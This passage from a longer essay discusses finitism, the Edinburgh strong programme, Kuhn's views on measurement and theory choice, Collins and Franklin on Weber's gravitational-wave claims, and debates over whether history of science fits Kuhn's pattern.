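Barnes generalised this into finitism, the thesis that past uses of a concept never fix its next use, so each new application is a judgement. It is called finitism because people have only ever applied a concept to a finite number of things. Barnes illustrates the thesis in *Concept Application as Social Activity* with an imaginary society that has never studied human pregnancy. Its members learned the word "child" from seeing children and the word "fetus" from seeing animal embryos in laboratories. When they begin to study human pregnancy, some say the womb contains a fetus and others say it contains an unborn child. Each side can point to real resemblances, but there is no scale for weighing resemblances against differences.

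A definition would not settle the dispute. If someone says that a child must, by definition, be able to live outside the womb, the other side can reply that this was only a belief about the children people had seen so far, and that it has turned out to be false. Even if everyone accepts the definition, they still have to decide what counts as being able to live outside the womb, and they can explain that only with more definitions or examples. Saying that the thing in the womb later becomes a child does not help either, since a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and nobody calls a caterpillar a butterfly.

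Whichever word a society adopts may come to seem obviously right. Barnes imagines that members of a very devout society would see an unborn child at a glance, while people with a more scientific outlook would see a fetus. He thinks that people's interests often explain which word prevails, as when supporters and opponents of abortion choose different words.

In a 1996 book, Barnes, David Bloor and John Henry broke finitism down into five claims, which Tyfield (2008) lists in *The impossibility of finitism*:

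- The future applications of a term are open.
- No classification is ever beyond challenge.
- People can revise any classification.
- Each application of a term affects later applications of it.
- Applications of one term affect applications of others.

For example, once people have called one thing in the womb a fetus, they have a precedent for calling the next one a fetus, and they have limited the use of "child".

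Barnes knew that people usually apply words without thinking, as when someone sees a cat and at once thinks "cat". But he held that the same argument applies even here, because the next cat also differs from every earlier one. In his view, people agree on what to call it because they have similar senses and training, not because the word's meaning requires it. This account makes two different situations sound too much alike. The imaginary society has a choice to make, whereas nobody looking at an ordinary cat has any reason to call it something else.

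### Why scientists agree so often

If scientists could extend their examples in so many ways, we need to explain why they agree. Merton had attributed their agreement to shared norms. But, as Barnes argued in the 2002 chapter *Thomas Kuhn and the Problem of Social Order in Science*, a norm does not determine how it should be applied. Scientists who accept that they should be sceptical must still decide how sceptical to be about a particular result.

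Self-interest does not explain the agreement either. The hope of recognition may lead scientists to share their results, but giving recognition to others takes effort, and a purely selfish scientist would leave it to colleagues. Barnes conjectured that scientists coordinate their judgements because they respect one another, but he gave no direct evidence for this. Such respect could preserve a shared mistake as easily as a sound practice.

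There may be less agreement to explain than Barnes supposed. In *Kuhn's Philosophy of Scientific Practice*, Joseph Rouse describes members of a scientific community as fellow practitioners rather than fellow believers. They can disagree about the fundamentals of their field as long as they can use one another's results. They ignore people whose work they cannot use, whatever those people believe.

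### Kuhn's table of measurements

Kuhn himself had described this kind of social standard in *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science* (1961). Physics textbooks often print a theory's predictions beside experimental results. Bloor's *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (2016) reproduces Kuhn's probably invented example of such a table. The last column here adds the size of the difference between each prediction and result.

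| Theory | Experiment | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.414 | 1.418 | 0.3 per cent |
| 1.732 | 1.725 | 0.4 per cent |
| 2.236 | 2.237 | 0.04 per cent |

Most readers would take such a table as evidence for the theory. Kuhn asked how close the numbers have to be to count as agreeing. They never match exactly, because instruments have limited precision and theories describe simplified situations. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* (Bokulich and Bocchi) takes its title from Kuhn's joke that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result" is a law of thermodynamics. Scientists can hope only for what he called reasonable agreement, and the standard varies by field. In the study of light spectra it meant agreement in the first six or eight digits, while in the theory of stellar brightness agreement within a factor of ten was often enough.

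Kuhn concluded that there is no general criterion for reasonable agreement between measurements and theory outside the practice of each field. Students have to find their field's standard in the tables in its textbooks, but textbook writers fill those tables with numbers that specialists already regard as agreeing with the theory. In Kuhn's words, "the only possible criterion is the mere fact that they appear", along with the theory, in a text that the profession accepts. Because the table defines reasonable agreement for its readers, it cannot also prove that the theory meets an independent standard.

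Suppose a student measures the first quantity as 1.400. The theory gives 1.414 but does not determine whether a one per cent discrepancy is serious. A student who has seen the table will suspect a mistake in the experiment. Kuhn thought that a theory without such tables would "not be so much untested as untestable", because nobody would know which results to count against it.

### Money and self-fulfilling prophecies

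Bloor thinks Kuhn discovered a social institution without recognising it as one, and compares reasonable agreement to money. A metal disc is a coin only because people treat it as one, and each does so because the others do. Similarly, a difference of 0.4 per cent is reasonable because textbook writers, teachers and researchers treat it as reasonable, each relying on the others. Such institutions have practical effects. People without anything that others accept as money may go hungry, and the student with a result of 1.400 may have to repeat the experiment.

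To explain how institutions last, Bloor extends Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. If depositors believe that their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton used the idea mainly to explain harmful things like bank failures and racial prejudice. Bloor points out that the same process supports a healthy bank, which stays sound partly because depositors trust it and leave their money there. Likewise, each person who follows a convention gives others more reason to expect people to follow it.

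Kuhn wrote that the physical sciences have self-fulfilling prophecies, and gave John Dalton's atomic theory as an example. Dalton held that elements combine in small whole numbers of atoms. Copper forms two compounds with oxygen, and his theory predicted that one would contain twice as much oxygen per gram of copper as the other. Kuhn noted in *Structure* that Joseph Proust, a very good chemist, had found a ratio of 1.47 instead of 2. Once chemists accepted Dalton's theory, they used it to decide which techniques needed improvement, and their results moved towards the predicted ratios.

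Chemists' beliefs did not change the composition of copper oxide in the way that depositors' beliefs can change a bank's condition. If Dalton had predicted a ratio of 3, chemists would not have kept getting that result as they improved their methods. Confidence in a theory affects where scientists look for errors and when they stop looking. It can help them find the right answer, but it can also lead them to keep a wrong one for years.

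### The speed of light

Bokulich and Bocchi's history of speed-of-light measurements shows both the need for conventions and the limits on them. In 1929 Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, compared the best available results. Albert Michelson, using a rotating mirror, had found 299,796 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. Jean Mercier, using electric waves on a wire, had found 299,700, with an uncertainty of 30. These values differ by only 0.03 per cent, less than any of the differences in Kuhn's table. But the gap is more than three times Mercier's uncertainty, so Birge did not regard it as reasonable agreement. An estimate of error gives physicists a reason to call a gap large or small, beyond what their textbooks have accepted.

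In 1941 Birge combined eight measurements of the speed of light, obtained by four different methods, into a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. By 1957 physicists had raised the value to about 299,792, a change of four times the stated uncertainty. Birge's colleague Ernest Lawrence suggested that so many careful people had made the same error because experimenters look for faults in their apparatus only until they get a result close to the accepted value. For some years, belief in the accepted value had helped to produce results that confirmed it. Physicists eventually found that the value was wrong, but they could not make a similar discovery about money, because a coin that everyone accepts is money for as long as they accept it.

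Scientific standards are therefore conventional in a limited sense. Measurements alone do not determine how large a gap a community should tolerate, but the community can decide this well or badly. The physicists who took over Birge's work preferred to state narrow ranges of error, because wide ranges would hide discrepancies that might lead to discoveries. In 1983 the value for the speed of light became a convention, when an international decision defined the metre so that light travels exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. Light could still slow down, but the metre would then become shorter and the number would stay the same. Similarly, a textbook table sets what a field calls agreement, but it does not change how far the theory's predictions are from the facts.

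Bloor goes further and argues against Popper's view that truth is absolute and consists in correspondence to the facts. Popper relied on the logician Alfred Tarski's formula that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Bloor compares the formula to a table with identical numbers in both columns. Such a table would be useless for teaching anyone what counts as agreement, and a teacher who received it from a student would suspect cheating. This is a good argument that a definition of truth does not tell scientists when to accept a theory. But Popper offered the formula to explain what truth is, and he never thought that scientists could be certain they had found it.

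### The pendulum as an institution

Bloor extends his argument from standards to physical objects. Children learn the word "pendulum" when someone shows them a few examples and corrects their mistakes. No two pendulums are identical, so children have to learn which things are similar enough to count. Without correction from other people, anything that seemed like a pendulum to a child would count as one, and the child could not use the word wrongly. Bloor concludes that even a word for a material object depends on a social standard, although the object itself does not depend on what people say about it.

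Physicists later connected the word with a law. For small swings, a pendulum of length l takes T = 2π√(l/g) to swing back and forth, which is about two seconds for a length of one metre. The formula leaves out the weight of the string, the size of the bob and the drag of the air. It also becomes less accurate for wider swings. If the bob swings out to 20 degrees on each side, each swing takes about 0.8 per cent longer than the formula predicts. Physicists have to learn which of these discrepancies to correct and which to ignore, as with the numbers in Kuhn's table.

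Bloor uses the pendulum to interpret Kuhn's remark that scientists work in a different world after a revolution. When Galileo's successors studied a swinging stone as a pendulum, the stone stayed the same, but people measured it differently and used it for new purposes. On this reading, the scientists' social world changes and the natural world does not. The advantage of this reading is that historians can study a social world, while nobody can know Hoyningen-Huene's world-in-itself.

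However, few people ever doubted that scientists' practices change in a revolution, so Bloor's reading removes much of what made Kuhn's claim interesting. It also doesn't easily explain Galileo, who saw the stone as a pendulum before any community shared his way of treating it. Bloor suspects that changes in what scientists see result from earlier social changes, but in this case the change in one man's view seems to have come first.

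### Nominalism and error

Wray calls Barnes's finitism an extreme form of nominalism, the view that only individual things exist and that people create the classes they sort those things into. Finitists can answer that things really do resemble one another, but in too many ways for nature to determine a single classification. Bloor adds that people respond to their material surroundings as well as to one another.

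The history of lead illustrates both the finitists' answer and its limits. In 1914 chemists found that lead from uranium ores had an atomic weight of about 206, while lead from thorium ores had one of nearly 208. They had long used atomic weight to identify elements, but they had also counted substances they could not separate chemically as the same element. Past use did not settle whether there was one element or two. Chemists decided to call both kinds lead, and came to define an element by the electric charge of its atomic nucleus. They had a choice, as a finitist would expect, but also a good reason for making it as they did, since an atom's nuclear charge determines nearly all of its chemical behaviour. Wray's criticism does apply to Barnes's claim that rival ways of classifying things "stand formally on a par", but a finitist does not need that claim, and the case of lead counts against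 it.

Critics also fear that if the community decides what is correct, it can never be wrong. Barnes replied that a whole community can come to reject its own routine practice. Doctors, for example, usually agree about who is dead. Barnes cited reports that puffer fish poison can slow the body's functions until they are almost undetectable, and that some diners whom everyone took for dead may have been alive. Doctors who believed these reports could conclude that they had all been using the word "dead" incorrectly.

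This shows that finitists can recognise errors that a community later corrects, but it does not account for errors that nobody ever discovers. If the diners were alive, they were alive whether or not any doctor found out. Barnes found this hard to say because he held that a statement is not definitely true or false when people have learned its terms from examples and the future use of those terms is still open.

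Tyfield objects that finitists confuse having many possible meanings with being able to mean anything. He discusses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding one and writes 1, 11, 111. The pupil has understood the instruction in an unexpected way, but it does not follow that the instruction could mean anything. Tyfield also argues that finitism would be unintelligible if it were true, so anyone who understands it has reason to reject it. A finitist can reply that understanding words means using them as other people do, and that finitism allows for this.

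The objection about many meanings is stronger, but it leaves room for a more modest view that past use rules out most applications of a concept and leaves some open for the community to settle. This view is enough to explain why physicists need examples of reasonable agreement and why chemists had to make a decision about lead.

### Differences within the community

These arguments leave the community a great deal to decide, so it matters who belongs to it and who has influence. Some scientists have more power and status than others, and a scientist may care about the opinion of several groups. Urry complained that Kuhn overlooked such differences and treated the community as if all its members took their values from their specialty and wrote only for one another. Some groups within a specialty may reinterpret the old paradigm or combine it with the new one instead of choosing between them.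 Urry also thought that the main paradigm always has rivals competing with it for dominance.

Urry suggested one reason some scientists become rebels. As a paradigm matures, less recognition is left to win, and established scientists take most of it. Scientists with little status then have a motive to ask more radical questions. Urry developed this idea from an analogy with Marx's account of capitalism and did not test it. He also wanted to know how scientific groups are connected with the rest of society, which Kuhn had largely left out.

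Kuhn allowed that scientists interpret shared values differently, but he said much less about how some scientists have more power than others. Birge's career shows why differences in power matter. When he began his work on physical constants, physicists in different countries were using inconsistent values. He went through the published experiments, rejected some results, recalculated others and recommended one value for each constant. According to Bokulich and Bocchi, this made him few friends. An international committee later took over the job. A more detailed account of how "the community" sets a standard would need to explain who compiles the tables, which results they leave out, and how a scientist whose result they reject can get them to reconsider.

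## Whether social causes explain what scientists believe

Kuhn wrote in *Structure* that observation must drastically restrict what scientists can believe but cannot determine it alone, so an "apparently arbitrary element" of personal and historical accident always helps to form a community's beliefs. He thought scientists adopt a new paradigm for many reasons, some from outside science, such as the sun worship that helped to make Kepler a Copernican. He added that an innovator's nationality or reputation can sometimes matter. Kuhn made these remarks only in passing, but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some sociologists and historians developed them into the thesis that social and political factors always decide the outcome of scientific revolutions.

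Kepler's case supports a weaker conclusion. He compared the sun to God the Father and thought it must be what moves the planets. He therefore measured their distances from the sun itself, not from the centre of the earth's orbit as Copernicus had. This choice helped Kepler discover that planets move in ellipses. But other astronomers did not have to share his feelings about the sun to see that his tables were much more accurate than earlier ones. His religious ideas help explain why he took up Copernicus's theory, but not why the profession later did. Kuhn wrote that we should ask less about what converts individuals than about how a community comes to form a single group again.

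### Bloor's four tenets

Bloor, who worked with Barnes at the University of Edinburgh, set out the strong programme in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He wanted to study scientific knowledge as scientists study anything else, by looking for causes. In an interview with Briatte (2007), he recalled that David Edge, the former radio astronomer who recruited the Edinburgh group, had probably selected people who shared this outlook. The programme has four tenets:

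- Causality: sociologists should look for the conditions that bring about beliefs.
- Impartiality: true and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures.
- Symmetry: the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs.
- Reflexivity: the same kinds of explanation must apply to sociology itself.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse, but the case of N-rays shows the difference. In 1903, eight years after Röntgen discovered X-rays, the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered another kind of radiation, N-rays, and many scientists reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that the experiment required, but Blondlot went on reporting the same readings. A historian who explains the belief in N-rays, but sees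 no need to explain the belief in X-rays because it was correct, violates impartiality. If the historian explains both beliefs, but attributes the belief in N-rays to national pride and the belief in X-rays to the evidence, the explanation is impartial but not symmetrical. To be symmetrical, the historian would ask in both cases what the physicists saw, what they expected to see and whose reports they trusted.

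Bloor was arguing against philosophers such as Larry Laudan, who held that when thinkers act rationally we need not look any further for the causes, but that irrational behaviour needs another explanation. Bloor called approaches that use social causes to explain only error the "weak programme".

Critics have tried to use reflexivity against Bloor. If social causes produce every belief, they also produce belief in the strong programme, so it may seem that nobody has a good reason to accept it. This doesn't follow, because a belief can have social causes and still be true. A child may believe that 7 × 8 = 56 only because a teacher drilled it into her. But if Bloor gives this reply, he must also accept that finding a scientific theory's social causes does not discredit it.

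### From an open choice to social interests

Kuhn's account of theory choice leads to the programme by a short argument:

1. Evidence and shared values often leave scientists free to choose different theories.
2. Scientists nevertheless choose, and most members of a community usually end up making the same choice.
3. Something besides evidence and shared values must therefore help to settle the matter.
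4. Scientists have interests, such as using the skills they already have or promoting a political cause, and a theory can serve these interests well or badly.
5. Interests are therefore among the causes that sociologists should look for.

The argument supports this modest conclusion, but it does not show that interests, rather than training, temperament or chance, usually settle the choice. It also does not account for change over time, since the evidence may leave a choice open in one decade and settle it in the next.

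Donald MacKenzie and Barnes looked for such interests in an early twentieth-century dispute about heredity. Benda (2012) describes their study in a Czech article, *Přezkoumání oprávněnosti Kuhnovy kritiky silného programu sociologie vědění*. The biometricians, led by Karl Pearson, analysed heredity statistically and thought evolution proceeds by small steps. The Mendelians, led by William Bateson, distrusted statistics in biology and thought evolution proceeds by jumps. Pearson's group could cite successful calculations of how people inherit height, and Bateson's could cite experiments on crossing peas.

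MacKenzie and Barnes considered whether the two paradigms were incommensurable. Pearson did complain that he and Bateson did not speak the same language, but he tried out Mendelian procedures himself and could restate parts of Mendel's theory in his own terms. They concluded that the groups disagreed because they wanted different things. Pearson wanted statistical methods that would apply everywhere, while Bateson was content with predictions that held under strictly controlled conditions. Pearson was also a eugenicist, who hoped to improve the population by controlling who had children, and a general method of predicting heredity would have helped him. MacKenzie and Barnes linked Bateson's views to a conservative distrust of such intervention. (MacKenzie explained Pearson's dispute with George Udny Yule about statistics in a similar way.)

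They did not claim that the link with politics was necessary, and they allowed that scientists may have purely scientific motives. But they insisted that social factors of some kind must have influenced the scientists' judgement, which is more than their evidence shows. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher calculated that many Mendelian factors acting together would produce the smooth variation that Pearson had measured. Fisher was as keen on eugenics as Pearson, so an interest in eugenics did not commit anyone to rejecting Mendel.

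### Debts to Hesse and Wittgenstein

Kuznetsov (2020), in *Социология или психология?*, disputes that the strong programme grew out of Kuhn's theory, although the argument from open choices makes it look like a radical version of that theory. He points out that Bloor never presented the programme as a development of Kuhn. In 1971 Bloor placed Kuhn and Popper in the same tradition, which he considered exhausted, because both held that theories must be testable and they differed mainly about when scientists should criticise the fundamentals.

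Kuznetsov argues that Bloor's main source was Mary Hesse, a philosopher at Cambridge. Hesse held that how people use a scientific word depends on both the situations in which they learn to apply it and a network of accepted laws. Someone who learned "fish" from examples may call a whale a fish, then stop after learning that whales breathe air and suckle their young. Hesse was describing scientific language, but Bloor treated her network as a model of all learning. If people learn in the same way inside and outside science, a religious or political idea can affect a scientific idea just as another scientific idea can, and need not be an intrusion.

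Bloor drew a different lesson from Wittgenstein's examples of pupils continuing a number series. In a 1973 paper, he argued that training and shared practice are part of what makes a continuation correct. This extended the sociology of knowledge to mathematics, which Mannheim had exempted. Kuhn was still important at Edinburgh, and Benda cites the sociologist Steve Fuller's report that *Structure* was the one book students in the science studies unit had to buy. In *Kuhn's social epistemology and the sociology of science*, Wray (2015) also counts Kuhn as a profound influence on the programme. Kuhn's historical examples probably made it plausible that the content of science needs a sociological explanation, while Hesse and Wittgenstein provided more of the theory.

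### Collins and the experimenters' regress

The best-known study of how scientists close an open question came from Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath who shared the Edinburgh group's commitment to symmetry. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that general relativity predicts. His detectors were aluminium bars weighing more than a tonne, with attached crystals that turned vibrations into electrical signals. A passing wave should make a bar vibrate, but the constant motion of the bar's own atoms also does this. Weber therefore looked for pulses that occurred at the same time in a bar in Maryland and another near Chicago.

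Some pulses coincide by accident. Suppose each bar produces 1,000 random pulses a day, and two pulses count as simultaneous if they are within half a second of each other. Each pulse in one bar then has a one-second window for a match, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so about 1,000 × 1,000/86,400, or 12, pairs a day will coincide by chance. Weber estimated the number of accidental coincidences by shifting one bar's record in time, which eliminates any real coincidences but leaves about as many accidental ones. He found more coincidences without the shift than with it, and attributed the excess to gravitational waves.

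Other physicists built their own detectors, and by 1975 almost none believed Weber. Collins interviewed many of them in 1972 and again a few years later. In the early interviews they disagreed about which experiments were any good, and they mentioned an experimenter's personality, university and nationality as well as technical matters.

Collins thought that the physicists looking for Weber's gravitational waves were caught in a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. To know whether a detector was good, they had to know whether it gave the right result. The right result depended on whether such waves were reaching the earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins had also studied people who built a type of laser, and they did not have this problem because they could check whether the laser vaporised concrete.

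Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding small electrical pulses of known energy into the bars and checking that the detectors registered them. Their method of processing the signals picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. He replied that real gravitational waves might produce pulses of a different shape, which his method would detect better. Collins concluded that calibration can settle such a dispute only if physicists already agree that the test pulse is sufficiently like the real signal. He argued that Weber could have rejected this assumption, and that by agreeing to calibrate, Weber gave up much of his freedom to explain away the critics' results. Collins also thought that the negative results became decisive only after Richard Garwin, a forceful critic, had campaigned against Weber's claims.

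### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, an American physicist and historian of science, answered in 1994 that the critics had good reasons to reject Weber's claims and had not relied on calibration alone. Several of them also analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method and still found no excess. This directly tested Weber's suggestion about the shape of the pulses, because a method better suited to real waves should have revealed them in other people's data too.

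Other checks could be made without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like. Weber reported coincidences between his detector and one run by David Douglass in Rochester, but the two groups had recorded the time differently, so the supposedly simultaneous pulses were more than four hours apart. Douglass also found an error in Weber's computer program that had created false coincidences. Garwin showed by simulation that an experimenter who tries several thresholds for what counts as a pulse, and keeps the best result, can produce an excess of coincidences from pure noise.

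Collins replied that Franklin had relied on the published record, from which much of the uncertainty had disappeared, and that none of these arguments forced Weber to give in. Collins was right that logic did not compel Weber, who defended his results until he died in 2000, but Franklin's argument does not require that it did. The mistake about time counts against Weber's method whatever one believes about gravitational waves, because the method had produced a positive result where there could be no signal. The physicists therefore had a way out of the circle, although they still had to judge how much weight to give each check as evidence, as Kuhn would have expected. Collins's study shows that persuasion helped to end the dispute, but gives little reason to think that political or professional interests decided it.

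In September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded gravitational waves from a pair of merging black holes. Relative to the length of the detector, the effect was roughly 100,000 times smaller than the smallest that Weber's bars could register. The LIGO physicists had tested their procedures in 2010, when a few of them secretly added a false signal to the data and the rest of the team found it. The success of calibration at LIGO shows that physicists can agree on a test signal before they have detected a real one, but it does not show that Weber's critics used calibration well in the 1970s.

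### Kuhn's 1991 lecture

Kuhn gave his fullest answer to the sociologists in "The Trouble with the Historical Philosophy of Science", a lecture at Harvard in November 1991. Holton (2016) remembers in *Steve's Question and Tom's Last Lecture* that Kuhn began by saying that people who called themselves Kuhnians held views he considered "damagingly mistaken". In *The Revolution That Didn't Happen*, the physicist Steven Weinberg quotes the lecture's most famous remark, that Kuhn was among those who found the claims of the strong programme "absurd, an example of deconstruction gone mad".

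Kuhn agreed with the sociologists that interests, politics, power and authority affect science. He also thought it necessary to study how scientists negotiate, because observations and experiments are often too ambiguous to produce agreement by themselves. But he objected that the strong programme left room for nothing else, so that nature had no part in forming beliefs about the natural world. On his reading of the programme, scientists negotiate according to their interests, the winners decide what is true, and talk of evidence and reason only conceals their power.

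Kuhn thought the sociologists had kept too much of the older philosophy. They still assumed that knowledge must rest on facts established independently of any theory, and when they found no such facts, they concluded that science does not produce knowledge. In his address a year earlier, Kuhn had argued that scientists never have to justify all their beliefs at once. They decide only whether to make a particular change, and meanwhile leave the beliefs they share in place. The physicists who examined Weber's claims took for granted how amplifiers and clocks work. On Kuhn's view, their decision could be rational even if some of these shared beliefs later turned out to be false.

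When scientists compare two sets of beliefs in this way, they rely on the shared values that Kuhn considered part of what makes their work science. He also thought that internal factors nearly always decide disputes in a mature science, above all the power of the competing theories to solve puzzles.

### The Edinburgh reply

Defenders of the programme say that Kuhn attacked a position they had never held. Benda notes that Kuhn first mentioned the programme in print in 1990, seventeen years after Bloor first stated it, and cited none of its main works when he criticised it. Bloor had already written in 1973 that it is simply wrong to treat knowledge as the product of interests alone, and that a sociologist must not ignore what people see, hear and touch. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes the programme's first tenet, under which there will be "other types of causes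 apart from social ones". More recently, Bloor called it a false stereotype that sociological explanations deny the role of the material world.

Barnes and Bloor also rejected the view that all beliefs are equally true. Two beliefs that contradict each other cannot both be true, and the claim that all beliefs are false would itself be false. They held only that a sociologist should ask what made a belief credible, whether it is true or false. Bloor did not regard scientific arguments as a disguise for power. He said sociologists have to start from the reasons scientists give, and then explain why those reasons convinced some people and not others.

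These passages show that Kuhn misdescribed the Edinburgh programme. His description fits Collins better. Collins had recommended studying scientific disputes as if nature had little or no influence on what scientists come to believe, though he meant this as a rule of method.

But the Edinburgh reply leaves a problem, because sociologists could still acknowledge the influence of nature in principle and ignore it in every actual explanation. They might reason that since both sides in a dispute face the same world, the world cannot explain why they disagree, so social causes must. This overlooks that people can be in contact with the same world in different ways. Weber and Douglass lived among the same gravitational waves, but Douglass had checked the computer program and Weber had not. This difference helps explain why Douglass was right, and it has nothing to do with either man's interests.

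### Internal and external causes

Wray attributes the difference between Kuhn and the Edinburgh school's strong programme to Kuhn's internalism, the view that the causes of scientific change lie mainly within the specialist community. Wray holds that the strong programme emphasises social factors at the expense of evidence and reasoning, and that Kuhn's internalism makes his work a contribution to the theory of knowledge rather than to sociology. Wray's reading fits what Kuhn said about mature science and his decision to omit most external conditions from *Structure*.

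Causes internal to a specialty can also be social, however, so the distinction between internal and external causes differs from the one between evidence and social causes. A physicist who trusts a result because it comes from a respected laboratory is responding to a social fact inside the specialty. So is a biologist who resists a theory because it would make years of training useless. MacKenzie and Barnes allowed that a group's research aims may have entirely internal causes. Kuhn's internalism therefore separates him from anyone who explains scientific beliefs mainly by class or politics, but less clearly from Barnes, whose account of how scientists extend their exemplars is mostly about life within the specialty.

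Wray also argues that Kuhn thought the sociology of science was indispensable to his project. Kuhn needed sociologists to explain how scientific communities train their members, divide into specialties and reach agreement, but he did not want them to replace the reasons scientists give with social causes.

### What still divides them

Benda concludes that Kuhn and the Edinburgh sociologists did not contradict each other on any of the points Kuhn criticised, and notes that Kuhn called his position very close to theirs. Benda's conclusion is right about the existence of the material world and the influence of interests, but Kuhn and the sociologists still disagreed about when an explanation is complete.

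Suppose astronomers adopt a theory because it predicts the planets' positions more accurately. For Kuhn, given their shared beliefs and values, this is a good reason for the change and also explains it. A follower of Bloor would also ask why accuracy mattered so much to these astronomers and why they trusted the measurements. As Freedman (2005) says, Bloor's programme is purely descriptive. Its supporters explain why people hold beliefs but do not try to establish whether people ought to hold them, whereas Kuhn wanted an account that did both.

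Bloor's further questions are legitimate, but they do not make Kuhn's answer unnecessary. If all the clocks in a town show the same time, one can explain each clock's reading by its gears and springs, whether it is right or wrong, and this satisfies symmetry. But to explain why the clocks agree, one also has to know whether their owners set them independently by the sun or copied the town hall clock. If they copied it, the clocks would agree even if it was wrong. Similarly, to explain why several groups of physicists reached the same result, a sociologist has to find out whether they had independent evidence or relied on one another. This also matters to anyone deciding whether to believe them. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* contains a related proposal, that sociologists should explain in social terms what makes science more rational than other pursuits.

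The remaining disagreement is about how often outside interests decide a dispute in a mature science. Kuhn thought they rarely do, while the Edinburgh sociologists left the question to case-by-case investigation. In the dispute about heredity, the biometricians and Mendelians disagreed for years while each had evidence the other could not easily explain, and Fisher's calculation then removed much of the reason for choosing between their views. If MacKenzie and Barnes were right about Pearson's politics, interests helped prolong that dispute but did not determine how it ended.

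## Whether the history of science shows Kuhn's pattern

Kuhn called crises the usual prelude to revolutions and thought that outside interests rarely decide a dispute in a mature science. Both are claims about frequency, which a reader might check by counting cases. Kuhn never did this count, and he later denied that his account was the kind of theory that could be tested this way.

### What kind of claim the pattern is

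In 1965 the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson questioned whether Kuhn was describing what has happened in science or only explaining how he would use the words "paradigm" and "revolution". A historical description would be informative but might be false. If Kuhn was only defining his terms, no historical fact could refute his account, but it would also tell us little about history.

Kindi (2005), in *The Relation of History of Science to Philosophy of Science*, argues that Kuhn's main reasons were philosophical from the start. Her best evidence is the chapter of *Structure* in which he denies that science grows by accumulation. Kuhn begins with the historical record, but then argues that cumulative growth is also improbable in principle, because a new paradigm that leads people to expect what used to be an anomaly must conflict with the old one about it.

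Scientists might avoid the conflict by restricting the old theory to cases it has already handled, for example by applying Newton's mechanics only at speeds that someone has measured. Kuhn replied that they could protect any theory this way, but they could then say nothing about phenomena nobody had yet observed, so nothing would surprise them and research would stop. This is a good argument that scientists must give up some expectations to explain an anomaly. It does not show how much else they must give up, which we can learn only by studying the history of science.

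In his 1991 lecture attacking the strong programme, Kuhn said that he could have derived many of his main conclusions from "first principles". This required only thinking of science as a process already under way, in which people decide whether to change particular beliefs. Kindi reads him as claiming that training on shared exemplars is what makes science possible. The difficulty she sees is that this claim needs evidence if it is about the world, and holds only for our present concept of science if it follows from the meaning of the word.

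Kindi's later chapter in *Kuhn and the History of Science* instead compares Kuhn's model to a yardstick, an image taken from Wittgenstein. Historians lay the model against an episode to bring out similarities and differences, without claiming that the episode must fit. This reading agrees with Kuhn's remark to his former student John Heilbron that he did not "expect it to match the record". It agrees less well with the 1970 postscript, where Kuhn offered descriptive generalisations as evidence for his theory. The statement that crises usually precede revolutions is also unlike a yardstick, because it can be true or false.

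Kindi cites the historian Lorraine Daston, who reports that most of her colleagues have given up the idea that a general structure could fit the history of science. They now prefer detailed studies of particular places and periods. Some historians also reject Kuhn's own examples. Ursula Klein has called the chemical revolution a revolution that never happened, although Hoyningen-Huene and Hasok Chang think it fits Kuhn's account. *Against revolutions* rejects the category of revolution and traces its popularity to the decades around 1900, when it gave a historical lineage to an alliance of science, industry and imperial power. According to *Goethe Was Right*, historians neglect *Structure* because they now study the social history of scientific practice, and *Structure* contains little of it.

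Daston's view has met resistance too. *A Structure for History* warns against writing history without an explicit philosophical framework. Episodes can differ and still share a pattern, just as a disease can have a typical course even though patients differ. Historians who study one case at a time will have difficulty telling whether such a pattern exists.

### Kuhn's book on Planck

Kuhn had a good opportunity to apply his own pattern in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978), his book on the origin of quantum physics, but reviewers were puzzled to find no paradigms, anomalies or crises in it. The sociologist Trevor Pinch wrote that *Structure* might as well never have existed.

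The book is about Max Planck, who wanted to explain how much radiation a hot, perfectly absorbing body gives off at each frequency. Potters describes Planck's reasoning in *Opening up HPS-debates*. Planck imagined electric oscillators exchanging energy with the radiation inside a cavity, and in 1900 he calculated how many ways they could share a given amount of energy. To count these ways, he divided the energy into portions of size ε = hν, where ν is an oscillator's frequency and h is a constant. Ludwig Boltzmann had used the same device for gas molecules, but he could make his portions as small as he liked. Planck could not, because an established law of radiation required their size to be proportional to the frequency.

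Physicists usually thought Planck had discovered in 1900 that an oscillator can have only the energies 0, hν, 2hν and so on. Kuhn thought instead that Planck divided energy into portions of size hν only for counting, much as a census can group people's ages by decade without implying that every age is a multiple of ten. On Kuhn's account, Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest were the first to derive Planck's law from restricted energies, in 1906. The historian Martin Klein replied that the quanta were in Planck's theory whatever Planck believed, and others think Planck deliberately left the question open.

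Kuhn later explained that he had deliberately avoided his philosophical vocabulary because people who write history to support a philosophy usually write bad history. Looking back, he was generally satisfied with how well the history fit his philosophy. He thought that Boltzmann's calculation had served Planck as an exemplar and that the revolution had begun in 1906. Insofar as there was a crisis, he thought it came from the difficulty of reconciling Planck's derivation with classical physics.

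Adam Timmins objects that the book describes no crisis before 1906, and Jochen Büttner and two colleagues make the same objection. Timmins finds no real crisis until around the Solvay conference of 1911, where the book ends. Potters answers that normal science and crisis are ways of working rather than periods, so a few physicists could be in crisis while the rest carried on as before. He adds that Kuhn claimed only that the revolution started in 1906.

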